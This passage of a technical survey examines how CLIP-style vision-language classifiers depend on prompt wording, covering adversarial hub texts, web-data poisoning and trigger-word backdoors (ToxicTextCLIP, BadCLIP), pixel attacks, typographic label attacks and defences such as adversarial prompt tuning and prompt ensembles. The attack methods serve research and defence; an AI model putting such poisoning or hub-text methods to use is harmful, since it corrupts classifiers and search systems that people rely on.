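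The label "bitmap" seems to account for much of the attack's effect. Horses, cars and trucks make up 30% of CIFAR-10. If CLIP assigned "equidae" only to horses and "automobile insurance" only to cars and trucks, "bitmap" must account for at least 22.7 of the 52.7 points. The attack makes the classifier less useful, but the 52.7-point figure overstates how often CLIP chose a false label.

### Why one class can attract many images

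An added class doesn't need to resemble each image closely. It only needs to be a little more similar to it than the correct class is. If $m$ is the average of all the image embeddings, the similarity between an image $f$ and a class prompt $w$ splits into two parts:

$$f\cdot w = m\cdot w+(f-m)\cdot w$$

The term $m\cdot w$ is the prompt's average similarity to the whole collection, so it is the same for every image. The other term depends on how the image differs from the average. A prompt with a large enough $m\cdot w$ can score highest even on images that have nothing to do with it.

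In a sample of 15 classes from CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues found that the average similarity between images and class prompts was 0.20 over all pairs and 0.26 over correct pairs, a difference of only about 0.06. A new prompt with a similarity slightly above 0.26 to every image would therefore score higher than the correct class on a large share of the images.

A hub is a point that is close to unusually many others. The best possible hub for a set of images points in the same direction as $m$. Liang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.47 between two COCO images, which implies that a text embedding pointing exactly along $m$ would have an average similarity of $\sqrt{0.47}$, or about 0.69, to the images. Real texts can't get that close, because CLIP puts texts and images in different parts of the space, but they don't need to get that close to be hubs.

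Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, looked for real texts with this property. They trained a language model to turn an embedding back into text, gave it the average embedding of COCO images, and kept the best of the 4,096 texts it produced. They then replaced that text's tokens one at a time with whichever token raised the average similarity most. For CLIP ViT-B/32, this step took about three and a half hours on eight GPUs.

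The result was 23 tokens of near-nonsense beginning "today color photo". Its average similarity to COCO test images was 0.337, compared with 0.304 for the images' human-written captions. The hub text for one version of ViT-L/14 was "photo taken using dnskarchivesdgs unparalleled". Deguchi and colleagues suspect that words such as "photo" help because they are common in CLIP's training captions.

They then added each model's hub text to a collection of captions and had the model pick the best caption for each image. This works like classification with a very long label set, with the hub text as one extra class. The table shows how often the model's first choice was a correct caption. Flickr30k is another collection of captioned photographs, which they hadn't used to find the hub texts.

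| Model | COCO | COCO with hub text | Flickr30k | Flickr30k with hub text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 50.5% | 44.2% | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 57.0% | 52.4% | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 64.7% | 59.7% | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| AltCLIP | 57.9% | 50.4% | 85.5% | 69.6% |
| DFN5B ViT-H/14 (378 pixels) | 70.4% | 41.1% | 92.2% | 63.4% |

DFN5B, an Apple model, was the most accurate on both datasets before the attack and lost the most accuracy. Adding a thousand copies of the hub text instead of one barely changed these figures, since identical texts get identical scores.

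Deguchi and colleagues didn't test class prompts. The loss could well be larger with class prompts, because the hub text would compete with a few short prompts rather than thousands of detailed captions, some of which match an image very closely. ViT-B/32's hub text had an average similarity of 0.337 to COCO images, while the correct prompts in Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 sample averaged only 0.26 with the same model. But CIFAR's tiny pictures are very different from COCO's photographs, so an attacker might need to search for a new hub text.

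An attacker can also exploit the same weakness by altering the image instead of the text. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) changed the pixels of an image to bring its embedding close to the centre of the text embeddings in ImageBind, a model that handles images, text and sound. The altered image had an average similarity of 0.392 to text queries, compared with 0.311 between ordinary images and their own captions.

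Classes can also become hubs without an attacker. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* examines a correction that moves CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other. Moving the images changes $m$, which raises $m\cdot w$ more for some classes than for others. When the correction was too strong, predictions were concentrated in a few classes. The classes that the shift favoured tended to receive the most images, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 over ten datasets.

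A user can easily look for an attracting class, even without correct labels, by counting how many images each class receives and investigating any with a surprisingly large share. Removing an added class restores all the earlier predictions, but a user can reverse an edit to the template only if they kept the original.

### Text planted in training data and learned prompts

An attacker who can't change the prompts may be able to influence the encoders, because CLIP's training pairs come from the web, where anyone can publish an image with a misleading caption. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who plants between one and 10,000 such pairs and knows nothing about the model.

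One version of the attack targets a single image. For example, the attacker pairs a picture of a particular boat with captions about dogs, so that the trained model classifies that picture as a dog. A second version creates a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. The attacker plants captions containing a chosen word or sentence, and the model learns to match any text containing that trigger to images of a class the attacker chose. If that class were boats and the trigger later appeared in the prompt for "cat", the prompt could match pictures of boats.

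Captions about the target class often describe a background that doesn't suit it, which weakens the attack. Yao and colleagues therefore select captions whose background fits the class and generate more like them. In the best cases, the single-image attack succeeded 95.83% of the time, and the backdoor made an image of the attacker's class the first search result 98.68% of the time. Three existing defences failed to stop the attacks. Rewording the prompts wouldn't undo the single-image attack, because the model has learned the wrong association for the image itself.

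An attacker can also hide a backdoor in a learned prompt. The prompt's context consists of vectors fitted to data, so a user who downloads it can't read it for signs of tampering. In BadCLIP, a 2024 attack by Bai and colleagues, the attacker interferes while the prompt is being learned. The attacker jointly trains a pattern to add to images and a network that generates the prompt's context, so that the pattern and the malicious prompt work together.

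## Does the wording matter when the image has been tampered with?

When an attacker has altered an image's pixels, rewording the prompts rarely corrects the prediction, and an attacker who knows the new wording can attack again. Prompts fitted to attacked images help more, but only if the image encoder is already somewhat resistant to such attacks. Changing the prompts works better when someone has written a wrong label inside the picture.

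### Where the prompt enters an attack

To make an adversarial image, an attacker looks for the small pixel change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\;y;\;W')$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is its true class, $W'$ holds the embeddings of the prompts the attacker uses, and $L$ is the loss, as in attacks on text. The budget $\epsilon$ limits how much any colour value can change. Colour values have 256 levels, so a budget of 1/255 allows a change of one level and 4/255 allows four. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats.

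The attacker needs class text to compute the loss, but the defender may classify the attacked image with different text. By the flip condition, the classifier then picks the correct class only if the defender's wording raises the correct class's similarity, relative to the wrong class's, by more than the lead the attack gave the wrong class.

An attacker can keep altering the image after the label has changed, which increases the wrong class's lead over the correct one. Fort's attacks in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* (January 2021) typically raised the wrong class's score above 90% in fewer than 100 steps. At a temperature of 0.01, a score that high puts the wrong class at least 0.022 ahead of the correct one. That is more than four times the median margin of 0.005 that Ren and colleagues measured on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, so a rewording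 that would change the labels of many ordinary images may be too weak to restore the correct label on an attacked one.

### Do attacks carry over to other wordings?

Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested six prompts in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked images using each prompt, then classified each set of attacked images using all six. The table shows some of the results as robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier still gets right, averaged over 11 datasets. The random-letter prompt was "nsek ljsd iofw enjk" followed by the class name.

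| Defender's prompt | Attack with bare name | Attack with "a photo of a" | Attack with "an image of a" | Attack with random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare name | 9.97% | 10.47% | 10.53% | 12.18% |
| "a photo of a" | 11.32% | 10.40% | 10.59% | 13.61% |
| "an image of a" | 11.16% | 10.47% | 10.42% | 13.40% |
| Random letters | 9.52% | 9.72% | 9.73% | 8.53% |

The attack was strongest, or within 0.06 points of the strongest, when the attacker used the defender's own prompt, but a sensible guess at that prompt worked almost as well. When the defender switched from "a photo of a" to "an image of a" without telling the attacker, robust accuracy rose only from 10.40% to 10.47%. The largest gain from a mismatch was 3.21 points, when the attacker used random letters and the defender used "a photo of a".

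These accuracies closely match the 10.3% that Li and colleagues report elsewhere for an image encoder trained on attacked images, with a budget of 4/255, so the grid probably shows results for that encoder rather than ordinary CLIP.

Fort had already tested whether changing the class names matters. After Fort altered a CIFAR-10 picture of an aeroplane so that CLIP classified it as a "frog", replacing the labels with synonyms led CLIP to classify it as a "toad". Attacks also worked when the labels were descriptions, such as "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers" for a deer, but "to a much lower extent". Fort gives examples but no success rates.

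A more recent result seems to show the opposite. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures of six kinds of animal to make them less similar to the prompt "A photo of a {label}". This worked for every picture, but only 64.8% also became less similar to descriptions written by a language model, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill". On a third measure, which compares such descriptions with separate patches of the picture, 28.6% became less similar.

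The two experiments measured different things. Fort pushed each image towards a chosen wrong class and checked the label. Zhang and colleagues pushed each image away from one text and checked its similarity to the correct class, without comparing that with its similarity to rival classes. An image can become more similar to its correct description and still get the wrong label if its similarity to a rival description rises more. The label can also stay the same if an attack mostly moves the image away from whatever "A photo of a" contributes to every prompt, because all the similarities then fall together.

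The 28.6% figure also reflects more than the text, because cutting the picture into patches disturbs the pixel pattern that the attacker computed for the whole picture. The attack might have weakened even with the original template. The 64.8% figure is better evidence about wording, and it agrees with Fort's finding that attacks carry over less well to long descriptions than to synonyms.

However, researchers disagree about small rewordings. Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks built with "A photo of a {label}" often fit that phrasing too closely to work against "An image of a {label}". In Li and colleagues' grid, the same change of wording changed robust accuracy by 0.05 to 0.19 points. The two groups may have had different encoders in mind, but the grid is the stronger evidence because it measures robust accuracy directly.

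### Fitting the prompt to attacked images

Li and colleagues went on to learn a better prompt. Their method, Adversarial Prompt Tuning, replaces the words before the class name with vectors and leaves both encoders unchanged. Each training step has two parts:

1. Alter a batch of labelled images so that they fool the classifier with its current prompt.
2. Adjust the vectors to lower the loss on those altered images.

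The prompt changes at every step, so the attack has to change with it. Li and colleagues also tried attacking every image with the fixed prompt "a photo of a". This takes less computation because the software can reuse the altered images' embeddings, but it worked much less well. *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier method that similarly stores the embeddings of attacked images and fits the prompt to them.

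The table shows averages over 11 datasets with an attack budget of 4/255. At test time, the attacker knew and used the learned prompt. "All" means the whole training set, except for ImageNet, where it means 100 images per class.

| Classifier | Training images per class | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | None | 33.0% | 10.3% |
| Learned context, shared by all classes | 1 | 33.1% | 11.4% |
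| Learned context, shared by all classes | 16 | 51.1% | 20.2% |
| Learned context, shared by all classes | All | 54.9% | 24.8% |
| Learned context, one for each class | All | 59.4% | 27.0% |
| Linear layer, no text | All | 54.9% | 27.5% |

Even a single learned vector in front of the class name gained 13 points on unaltered images and 8.5 on attacked ones. But an ordinary linear layer trained on attacked images with no text at all (last row) was as robust as the best learned prompt. Most of the gain over hand-written prompts therefore seems to come from fitting the class weights to labelled images from the task, rather than from the wording.

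A fairer baseline is a prompt learned from the same number of unaltered images. Compared with that baseline, training the prompt on 16 attacked images per class raised accuracy on attacked images by 3.5 to 16.8 points, depending on the dataset, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 1.3 to 7.9 points.

Much less of the benefit carries over to new classes. Li and colleagues learned a one-vector prompt on ImageNet and tested it on the ten other datasets. Average robust accuracy was 12.1%, compared with 10.3% for hand-written prompts, and over 40% of the total gain came from Pets. On four other test sets, which have ImageNet classes but different kinds of pictures, a learned shared context gained 0.3 to 1.6 points.

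The method also depends on the image encoder. All these results used an encoder that an earlier method, TeCoA, had trained on attacked ImageNet images. Li and colleagues report that neither their learned prompts nor the linear layer made ordinary CLIP much more robust. When tiny pixel changes can move the image embedding almost anywhere, a small set of text vectors can't correct the resulting errors.

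Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, went further by inserting learned vectors into both encoders. Their loss rewards correct predictions on unaltered images and penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked copy. With 16 images per ImageNet class and an attack budget of 1/255, the method reached an average robust accuracy of 25.1% on other datasets. An earlier method that learned only image-side vectors needed all of ImageNet to reach 25.2%, and training took 49.9 days on one GPU, compared with 0.7 days for the newer method.

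In some of their runs, the learned text vectors settled on values that gave an image and its attacked copy the same scores without classifying either well. The penalty for differences between the scores dropped to zero, while the loss on unaltered images stayed high. Computing the text vectors from the image vectors, instead of the other way round, prevented this.

Robustness was again weaker on new classes. When the researchers trained on half of each dataset's classes, robust accuracy was 38.1% on those classes and 21.9% on the others. A simpler method that also learned vectors for both encoders scored 32.4% and 21.6%, so nearly all of the improvement was on classes seen in training. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, also found that robustness on unseen classes falls rapidly as such training continues. To counter this, they train decoy prompts to absorb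 misleading features and keep the main prompt at right angles to the decoys. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning*, attribute overfitting to using a single prompt and report that learning several prompts helps more than learning a longer one.

### Using varied text to train the image encoder

Varied wording can also help at an earlier stage, by producing better attacks to train the image encoder on. Zhang and colleagues had a language model describe each class and kept the five descriptions closest to the class name, to filter out false ones. Their semantic-ensemble attack then alters an image to lower its average similarity to all five. For embeddings of length 1,

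$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} f\cdot w_m=f\cdot\bar{w}$$

where $w_m$ is the embedding of description $m$ and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the five. Attacking five descriptions is therefore no harder than attacking one text. The attacker only has to replace one vector with another.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on these attacks, using a 200-class version of ImageNet. Its robust accuracy on 15 other datasets averaged 35.4%, compared with 31.5% for the best earlier method. Against AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, the advantage shrank to 1.2 points (30.1% against 28.9%). The new encoder also did better than the earlier one with each of 13 prompt templates, averaged over three datasets. The defender still uses ordinary prompts in these tests, so the improvement comes from the encoder.

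In *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment*, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2025) attacked both the images and the prompts during training, altering the pixels and slightly shifting the vectors of the words around the class name. Each class had 20 rewordings, such as "This is a picture of a lion", and 20 negations, such as "This is not a picture of a lion". Training moved the embeddings of an image and its altered copies towards the rewordings and away from the negations. Dong and colleagues report that the negations raised robust accuracy by only 0.25 points, which is unsurprising because CLIP's text encoder represents "not" poorly.

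The resulting model got 61.7% of unaltered images right, averaged over 15 datasets, and 43.9% of images attacked with a budget of 1/255. The best earlier method managed 39.7% on the attacked images. Dong and colleagues then tested attacks on the text as well:

| What the attacker changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7% |
| Pixels only | 43.9% |
| Text only (two attacks) | 40.8% and 40.4% |
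| Pixels and text (two attacks) | 30.2% and 29.5% |

Changing both the image and the prompt did much more damage than changing either alone. Replacing words can change what a label means, so some of the loss from the text attacks may not reflect a weakness in the classifier. Dong and colleagues regard text attacks as less practical because the operator can keep the class prompts inside the system. That is reasonable for a fixed product, but operators can't keep the prompts private in a service that lets strangers define the categories.

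### Adapting the prompt to each image

Some defences change the prompt after the attacked image arrives. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) present one called RITA in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*. It makes 64 versions of each image by random cropping, resizing and flipping, and gives each class four learned prompts that start from "a photo of a". It adjusts the prompts in one training step per image, without using the correct label. RITA also stores high-confidence embeddings from earlier images to compare with new ones.

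To score class $k$, RITA matches the set of image versions with the set of prompts as cheaply as possible:

$$\min_{T}\sum_{n,m}T_{nm}\left(1-\cos(f_n,w_{k,m})\right)$$

Here $f_n$ is the embedding of image version $n$, $w_{k,m}$ is the embedding of prompt $m$ for class $k$, and $T_{nm}$ is the weight of the match between them. All versions have equal total weight, as do all prompts, and a further term, omitted here, encourages spreading the weight across matches. RITA predicts the class with the lowest cost. If each class had only one prompt, only one matching would be possible, and the cost would be 1 minus the average similarity between the prompt and the image versions. RITA would then rank the classes by this average, apart from the effect of its store of earlier embeddings.

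Plain averaging also accounts for most of the improvement in practice. The table shows averages over eight datasets for CLIP ViT-B/16 with a perturbation budget of 1/255.

| Method | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.2% | 1.8% |
| Average of the predictions for the image versions | 61.1% | 51.6% |
| R-TPT, an earlier method that adapts prompts | 61.1% | 50.5% |
| RITA | 62.0% | 52.7% |

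Averaging the predictions raised robust accuracy by 49.8 points, and everything else in RITA added 1.1 points. Cropping and flipping misalign the attacker's pixel pattern, and this misalignment seems to matter far more than the prompts.

Zhu and colleagues computed the attacks in this experiment on the original CLIP, so the attacker didn't know about the defence. They also tried an "adaptive" attack that accounted for the cropping and flipping. RITA's robust accuracy against it was 53.4%, higher than against the ordinary attack, and undefended CLIP's was also higher (6.1% instead of 1.8%). An attacker who knows the defence should be able to do at least as much damage as one who doesn't, so the adaptive attack was probably too weak to show how robust RITA is against such an attacker.

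RITA's robust accuracy fell to 35.0% with an attack budget of 4/255. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that existing test-time defences degrade sharply as attacks get stronger. *ATAC* (2025) claims "nontrivial robustness" against adaptive attacks, but its defence is on the image side: it corrects the image's embedding using altered copies of the image.

Changing the prompt therefore does not defend against an attacker who knows the new one, because the attacker can put the new embeddings into $W'$ and run the same search. In Li and colleagues' grid, the best and worst of the four sensible prompts differed by less than 0.7 points when the attacker knew which one the defender used. Picking a prompt at random for each image is also unlikely to help much, because the attacker can target the average of the candidates. A prompt learned from attacked images still helps somewhat when the attacker knows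 it, but only if the image encoder already resists attacks.

### Words written in the picture

In March 2021, OpenAI showed that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when a handwritten note reading "iPod" was stuck to it. An attacker can do this without gradients or access to the model, by guessing a class name and writing it on a note.

In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Fort pasted pictures of handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 images. Pasting the correct name onto each of the 10,000 test images raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. Wrong names changed the prediction in Fort's examples, and small pixel changes could then override the pasted name and make CLIP predict a third class. Pixel changes confined to the pasted picture often failed, perhaps because it covered only a small area.

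A photo of a dog wearing a tag that reads "mouse" has an image embedding close to the text embedding of "a photo of a mouse", because CLIP learned to match captions with pictures that contain the same words. Since the match depends on the text encoder as well as the image encoder, a defender can try to change the mouse prompt so that it matches mice but not the written word.

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, do this with one learned vector placed directly before the class name, as in "a photo of a [prefix] mouse". They trained it on 100 ImageNet classes, using pairs of images with and without a wrong class name printed on them. The loss has two parts:

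$$L=L_{\text{defence}}+3\,L_{\text{identity}}$$

The defence loss is low when the classifier, using prompts with the prefix, correctly classifies images that have text printed on them. The identity loss is low when prompts with and without the prefix give similar scores to clean images, which discourages the vector from changing what the class names mean. Training leaves both encoders unchanged, and the same vector works with new class names.

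Azuma and Matsui tested the prefix on ten standard datasets, on copies of those datasets with wrong names printed on the images, and on three collections of photographs of objects with real written labels. They compared the prefix with PAINT, which blends CLIP's image encoder with a version fine-tuned on images with text printed on them, and with a linear layer meant to remove spelling from the embeddings.

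| Method | Unaltered images | Printed words | Photographed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.55% | 34.59% | 46.82% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91% | 44.20% | 64.52% |
| PAINT | 59.63% | 49.93% | 55.00% |
| Linear layer | 49.50% | 37.44% | 63.61% |

The prefix raised accuracy by 17.7 points on photographed labels and lowered it by 0.64 points on unaltered images. The effect on unaltered images varied by dataset, with accuracy falling by 1.25 points on Cars but rising by 0.64 on Caltech101. On printed words, the prefix recovered only 36% of the accuracy that CLIP had lost, and PAINT did better.

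Changing the text is a more promising defence here than against pixel attacks, partly because the attacker is weaker. The written words in these tests were ordinary wrong labels, and nobody had searched for words that would get past the prefix. The prefix is also easy to add to an existing system, because users only have to re-encode their class prompts. PAINT changes the image encoder, so its users have to recompute every stored image embedding.

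## Does using many prompts instead of one remove the problem?

Averaging many prompts for each class makes a zero-shot classifier less sensitive to any single template and usually a little more accurate, but its predictions still depend on wording. Averaging partly cancels errors that differ from one template to the next, but it doesn't remove errors that all the prompts share, such as those caused by a badly chosen class name.

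### Averaging embeddings or averaging scores

A prompt ensemble inserts each class name into several templates and combines the results. Suppose there are $P$ templates, and $w_{c,p}$ is the embedding, of length 1, of class $c$ in template $p$. OpenAI's version averages the embeddings for each class and rescales the average to length 1:

$$\bar{w}_c=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}w_{c,p},\qquad \text{score}_c=\frac{f\cdot\bar{w}_c}{\lVert\bar{w}_c\rVert}$$

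Here $f$ is the image's embedding and $\lVert\bar{w}_c\rVert$ is the length of the average. The software computes each average once, so classifying an image takes no longer with 80 templates than with one.

The alternative is to treat each template as a separate classifier and average the similarities. This is almost the same, because the average similarity equals $f\cdot\bar{w}_c$ and the only difference is the division by $\lVert\bar{w}_c\rVert$. Averaging the logarithms of the softmax scores ranks the classes in the same order as averaging the similarities, since each template's log-softmax subtracts the same amount from every class. Majority voting, or averaging the softmax scores themselves, can give different results.

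The average of a class's prompt embeddings is shorter when the embeddings point in more varied directions, so rescaling the averages to unit length favours classes with more varied prompt embeddings. In an invented example, an image has an average similarity of 0.250 to the crane prompts and 0.252 to the heron prompts, and the average embeddings have lengths of 0.93 and 0.95. Heron scores higher before rescaling, but crane scores higher afterwards, by 0.269 to 0.265.

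The method of combining prompts seems to have little effect on overall accuracy. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) reports 77.46% accuracy on ImageNet from averaging embeddings and 77.19% from averaging log-probabilities.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision–Language Model Adaptation*, argue that averaging embeddings is a mistake because a class's images often form several clusters, such as dogs near water and dogs indoors, and the average may lie outside all of them. They average scores instead, to preserve the clusters. But their final score is a weighted sum of cosine similarities, which is equivalent to comparing the image with one vector per class. Any advantage must therefore come from how they train the prompt vectors and weights on labelled images.

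### Why averaging helps, and how much

Each template adds its own error to a class's similarity. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the errors of any two templates have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{P}}$$

If the errors are independent, their correlation $\rho$ is zero and 80 templates reduce the error to about a ninth of its original size. If $\rho$ is 0.25, 80 templates only reduce it to 51%, and no number of templates can reduce it below 50%. Ten templates reduce it to 57%, so most of the benefit comes from the first ten.

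Averaging also limits the effect of one bad template. If its embedding for a class shifts by $d$, the average of 80 shifts by $d/80$. In the earlier example of the crane and the heron, the relative shift of 0.007 that changed the prediction would shrink to about 0.00009 if the user reworded only one of 80 templates. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so changing one template can't move the average by more than 0.025 before rescaling.

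OpenAI reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) that averaging 80 templates raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.5 points over the single template "A photo of a {label}." Later tests with CLIP ViT-B/16 showed smaller gains. An and colleagues measured an increase from 66.72% to 68.32%, and Allingham and colleagues found a similar gain.

Some of the gain may come from choosing good templates rather than from averaging. Allingham and colleagues describe OpenAI's templates as the product of a year of manual tuning, and note that such tuning usually requires labelled images.

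### Descriptions written by language models

A template has to suit every class, so it can't mention a frog's eyes or a bridge's pillars. In *What does a platypus look like?*, Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2022) replaced templates with sentences written for each class. Their method, CuPL (Customized Prompts via Language models), uses GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to answer questions such as "What does a tree frog look like?" One answer was "A tree frog looks like a small frog with large eyes." For each ImageNet class, they asked five questions, collected ten answers to each, and averaged the 50 embeddings in the usual way.

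With CLIP ViT-L/14, CuPL raised ImageNet accuracy from 75.54% with OpenAI's 80 templates to 76.69%. Average accuracy over 15 datasets rose from 73.43% to 74.80%, and accuracy didn't fall on any of them. It rose most on textures, by 6.5 points, and by only 0.1 points on car models. A simpler version that used the same three questions for every dataset averaged 74.15% and did worse than the templates on car models and aerial scenes.

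In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022), Menon and Vondrick used short descriptors instead of full sentences. GPT-3 lists features of each class, and the software builds prompts such as "waffle, which has a round shape". The class's score is the average similarity between the image and these prompts. This method, often called DCLIP, also shows which descriptors contributed most to a prediction.

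DCLIP beats a single template but not always a large set of them. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured an average accuracy over eight datasets of 58.56% for DCLIP and 57.34% for CLIP with one template. But on ImageNet with the larger ViT-L/14, Pratt and colleagues report 75.00% for DCLIP, about half a percentage point less than with OpenAI's hand-written templates.

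### The test with random text

DCLIP adds information about each class and also averages several prompts. Roth and colleagues had reason to doubt that the information mattered. GPT-3 had described one class as both "steamed" and "fried", mentioned "a sour and spicy smell", and listed "webbed feet" for Peking duck, which is a dish in that dataset.

They therefore replaced the descriptors with random words, such as "foot loud", or random characters, such as "jmhj, !J#m", and called the method WaffleCLIP. They gave every class the same 30 random additions, averaged the prompts as before, and ran the method with seven random seeds. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32. The last column shows a separate test, in which a single prompt names a general concept that the classes share.

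| Dataset | One template | DCLIP | Random text | One prompt with a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.01 | 63.12 | 63.31 | Not used |
| ImageNetV2 (newer test images) | 54.71 | 55.82 | 55.92 | Not used |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.28 | 52.47 | 52.38 | 52.23 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 40.78 | 43.29 | 44.31 | 48.86 |
| Places365 (places) | 39.12 | 40.47 | 40.56 | 39.31 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 82.59 | 82.79 | 83.25 | 84.66 |
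| Pets (breeds) | 85.06 | 86.54 | 85.70 | 86.73 |
| DTD (textures) | 43.18 | 43.99 | 43.16 | Not used |
| Average | 57.34 | 58.56 | 58.57 | 58.96 |

Random text matched DCLIP's average almost exactly. With two other versions of CLIP, it scored slightly lower than DCLIP, at 68.95% against 69.14% for ViT-L/14 and 54.20% against 54.77% for ResNet-50. Four pairs of random additions were enough for competitive results, which is consistent with each additional prompt changing an average less.

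Random text also did better than hand-written templates. On eleven datasets, 30 templates drawn from OpenAI's 80 averaged 55.58% and random text averaged 56.31%.

Roth and colleagues then rearranged the real descriptors in several ways:

| Text added to the class name | ImageNet | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The class's own descriptors | 63.12 | 58.56 |
| The class's own descriptors, with the words shuffled | 62.57 | 57.55 |
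| Another class's whole list | 59.62 | 55.03 |
| Randomly drawn descriptors, different for each class | 61.37 | 56.82 |
| Five times as many of these | 62.81 | 58.02 |
| Randomly drawn descriptors, the same for every class | 62.89 | 58.16 |

Shuffling the words removed most of DCLIP's advantage over the single template, while giving every class the same irrelevant descriptors removed much less. Shared text does little harm because it shifts all classes by similar amounts, so most of the shift cancels when the classes are compared. Giving each class different irrelevant phrases shifts the classes unevenly, which lowered ImageNet accuracy below the single template's 62.01%. Using five times as many phrases averaged out most of this extra error.

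Roth and colleagues also tested scoring each class by its best-matching descriptor instead of the average over its descriptors. Mean accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below the single template's 55.01%. If CLIP could use details such as a round shape, the best match might be the most informative, so they take the drop as evidence that CLIP can't make use of the descriptors' meaning. But taking the maximum also favors descriptors whose scores are too high, so it could do worse than averaging even if the descriptors were informative.

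*AutoCLIP* (Metzen, Saranrittichai and Mummadi, 2023) uses simulated embeddings to compare averaging across templates with taking the maximum. Averaging works better when the template shifts every class in the same way, but the maximum works better when the shifts differ strongly between classes.

Adding random noise directly to the prompt embeddings didn't help. Noise centred on the original embedding averages out, leaving the same embedding with the same errors. Random words can help because they move the embedding away from the original, which changes part of the error.

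### Do the descriptions carry useful meaning?

Roth and colleagues' own results show that CLIP responds to the descriptors' meaning. Giving each class another class's descriptors lowered average accuracy to 55.03%, more than two points below the single template and well below random descriptors. Replacing the single template with real descriptors also changed more predictions from right to wrong or wrong to right than replacing it with random text did, even on datasets where random text was more accurate.

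Combining real and random descriptors, with the general concept also named, raised average accuracy across the eight datasets from 59.47% to 60.21%. But roughly half of the gain came from EuroSAT, and the real descriptors lowered the average on three further datasets by 0.1 points.

CuPL provides better evidence that the content of descriptions matters. It improved texture accuracy by 6.5 points, whereas random text left texture accuracy unchanged in Roth and colleagues' tests. The models and baselines differ, but averaging alone seems unlikely to produce such a large gain. A texture name such as "dotted" gives little information about the picture, so a sentence that describes the pattern adds more.

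Pratt and colleagues also used Shapley values to measure how much each part of an image affected the prediction. Shapley values divide the credit for a prediction among parts of the input by measuring the effect of adding each part to different combinations of the others. Regions mentioned in CuPL's descriptions affected the prediction more with those descriptions than with standard templates. This shows that CLIP used the descriptions, but it doesn't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from using them.

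Descriptions can also lower accuracy when they don't distinguish the classes. DCLIP reduced accuracy on car models by 1.46 points, and Roth and colleagues suspect this happened because GPT-3 gave different BMW models the same generic BMW descriptors. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, DCLIP lowered accuracy from 65.97% to 65.12%, while random text raised it to 67.31%.

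Roth and colleagues conclude that a language model is more useful for naming a general concept. They showed GPT-3 the class names, asked what the classes had in common, and inserted the answer into the prompt, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle." For EuroSAT, the concept was "land use", and accuracy rose from 40.78% to 48.86%. For ImageNet and the textures dataset, GPT-3's answers were too vague to use.

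But on EuroSAT, the concept's meaning can explain only a small part of the gain. Roth and colleagues also tried wrong concepts as a check. Labelling the satellite images "food" gave 47.81%, almost as good as "land use", while the more sensible "place" gave 40.61%, no better than naming no concept. On Pets, however, the right concept gave 86.73% and every wrong one scored below the original 85.06%. The results for dishes also favour the right concept. Naming what the classes have in common therefore helps when it clarifies ambiguous names, but the EuroSAT gain, the largest in the experiment, is poor evidence for this.

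### Giving better templates more weight

An ordinary ensemble gives "a satellite photo of a {}" the same weight as "a photo of a {}", even when every image shows a cat or dog. Weighted ensembles replace the plain average with $\sum_p\omega_p w_{c,p}$, where the weights $\omega_p$ add up to 1. Good weights are hard to find without labelled images.

Allingham and colleagues proposed zero-shot prompt ensembling (ZPE), which scores each template on a collection of unlabelled images. One simple score averages the similarity between each image and its best-matching class. A high score suggests that the template suits the collection, but it can also mean the template contains a common word. On ImageNet, "a example of a person practicing {}." scored highest, although the classes are mostly animals and objects.

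They identify two biases. Words that are frequent in CLIP's training captions tend to produce high similarities to all images. Words can also match something that is common in the test images but irrelevant to the classes, such as people in photographs of places. ZPE corrects for both by subtracting the average similarity over reference images:

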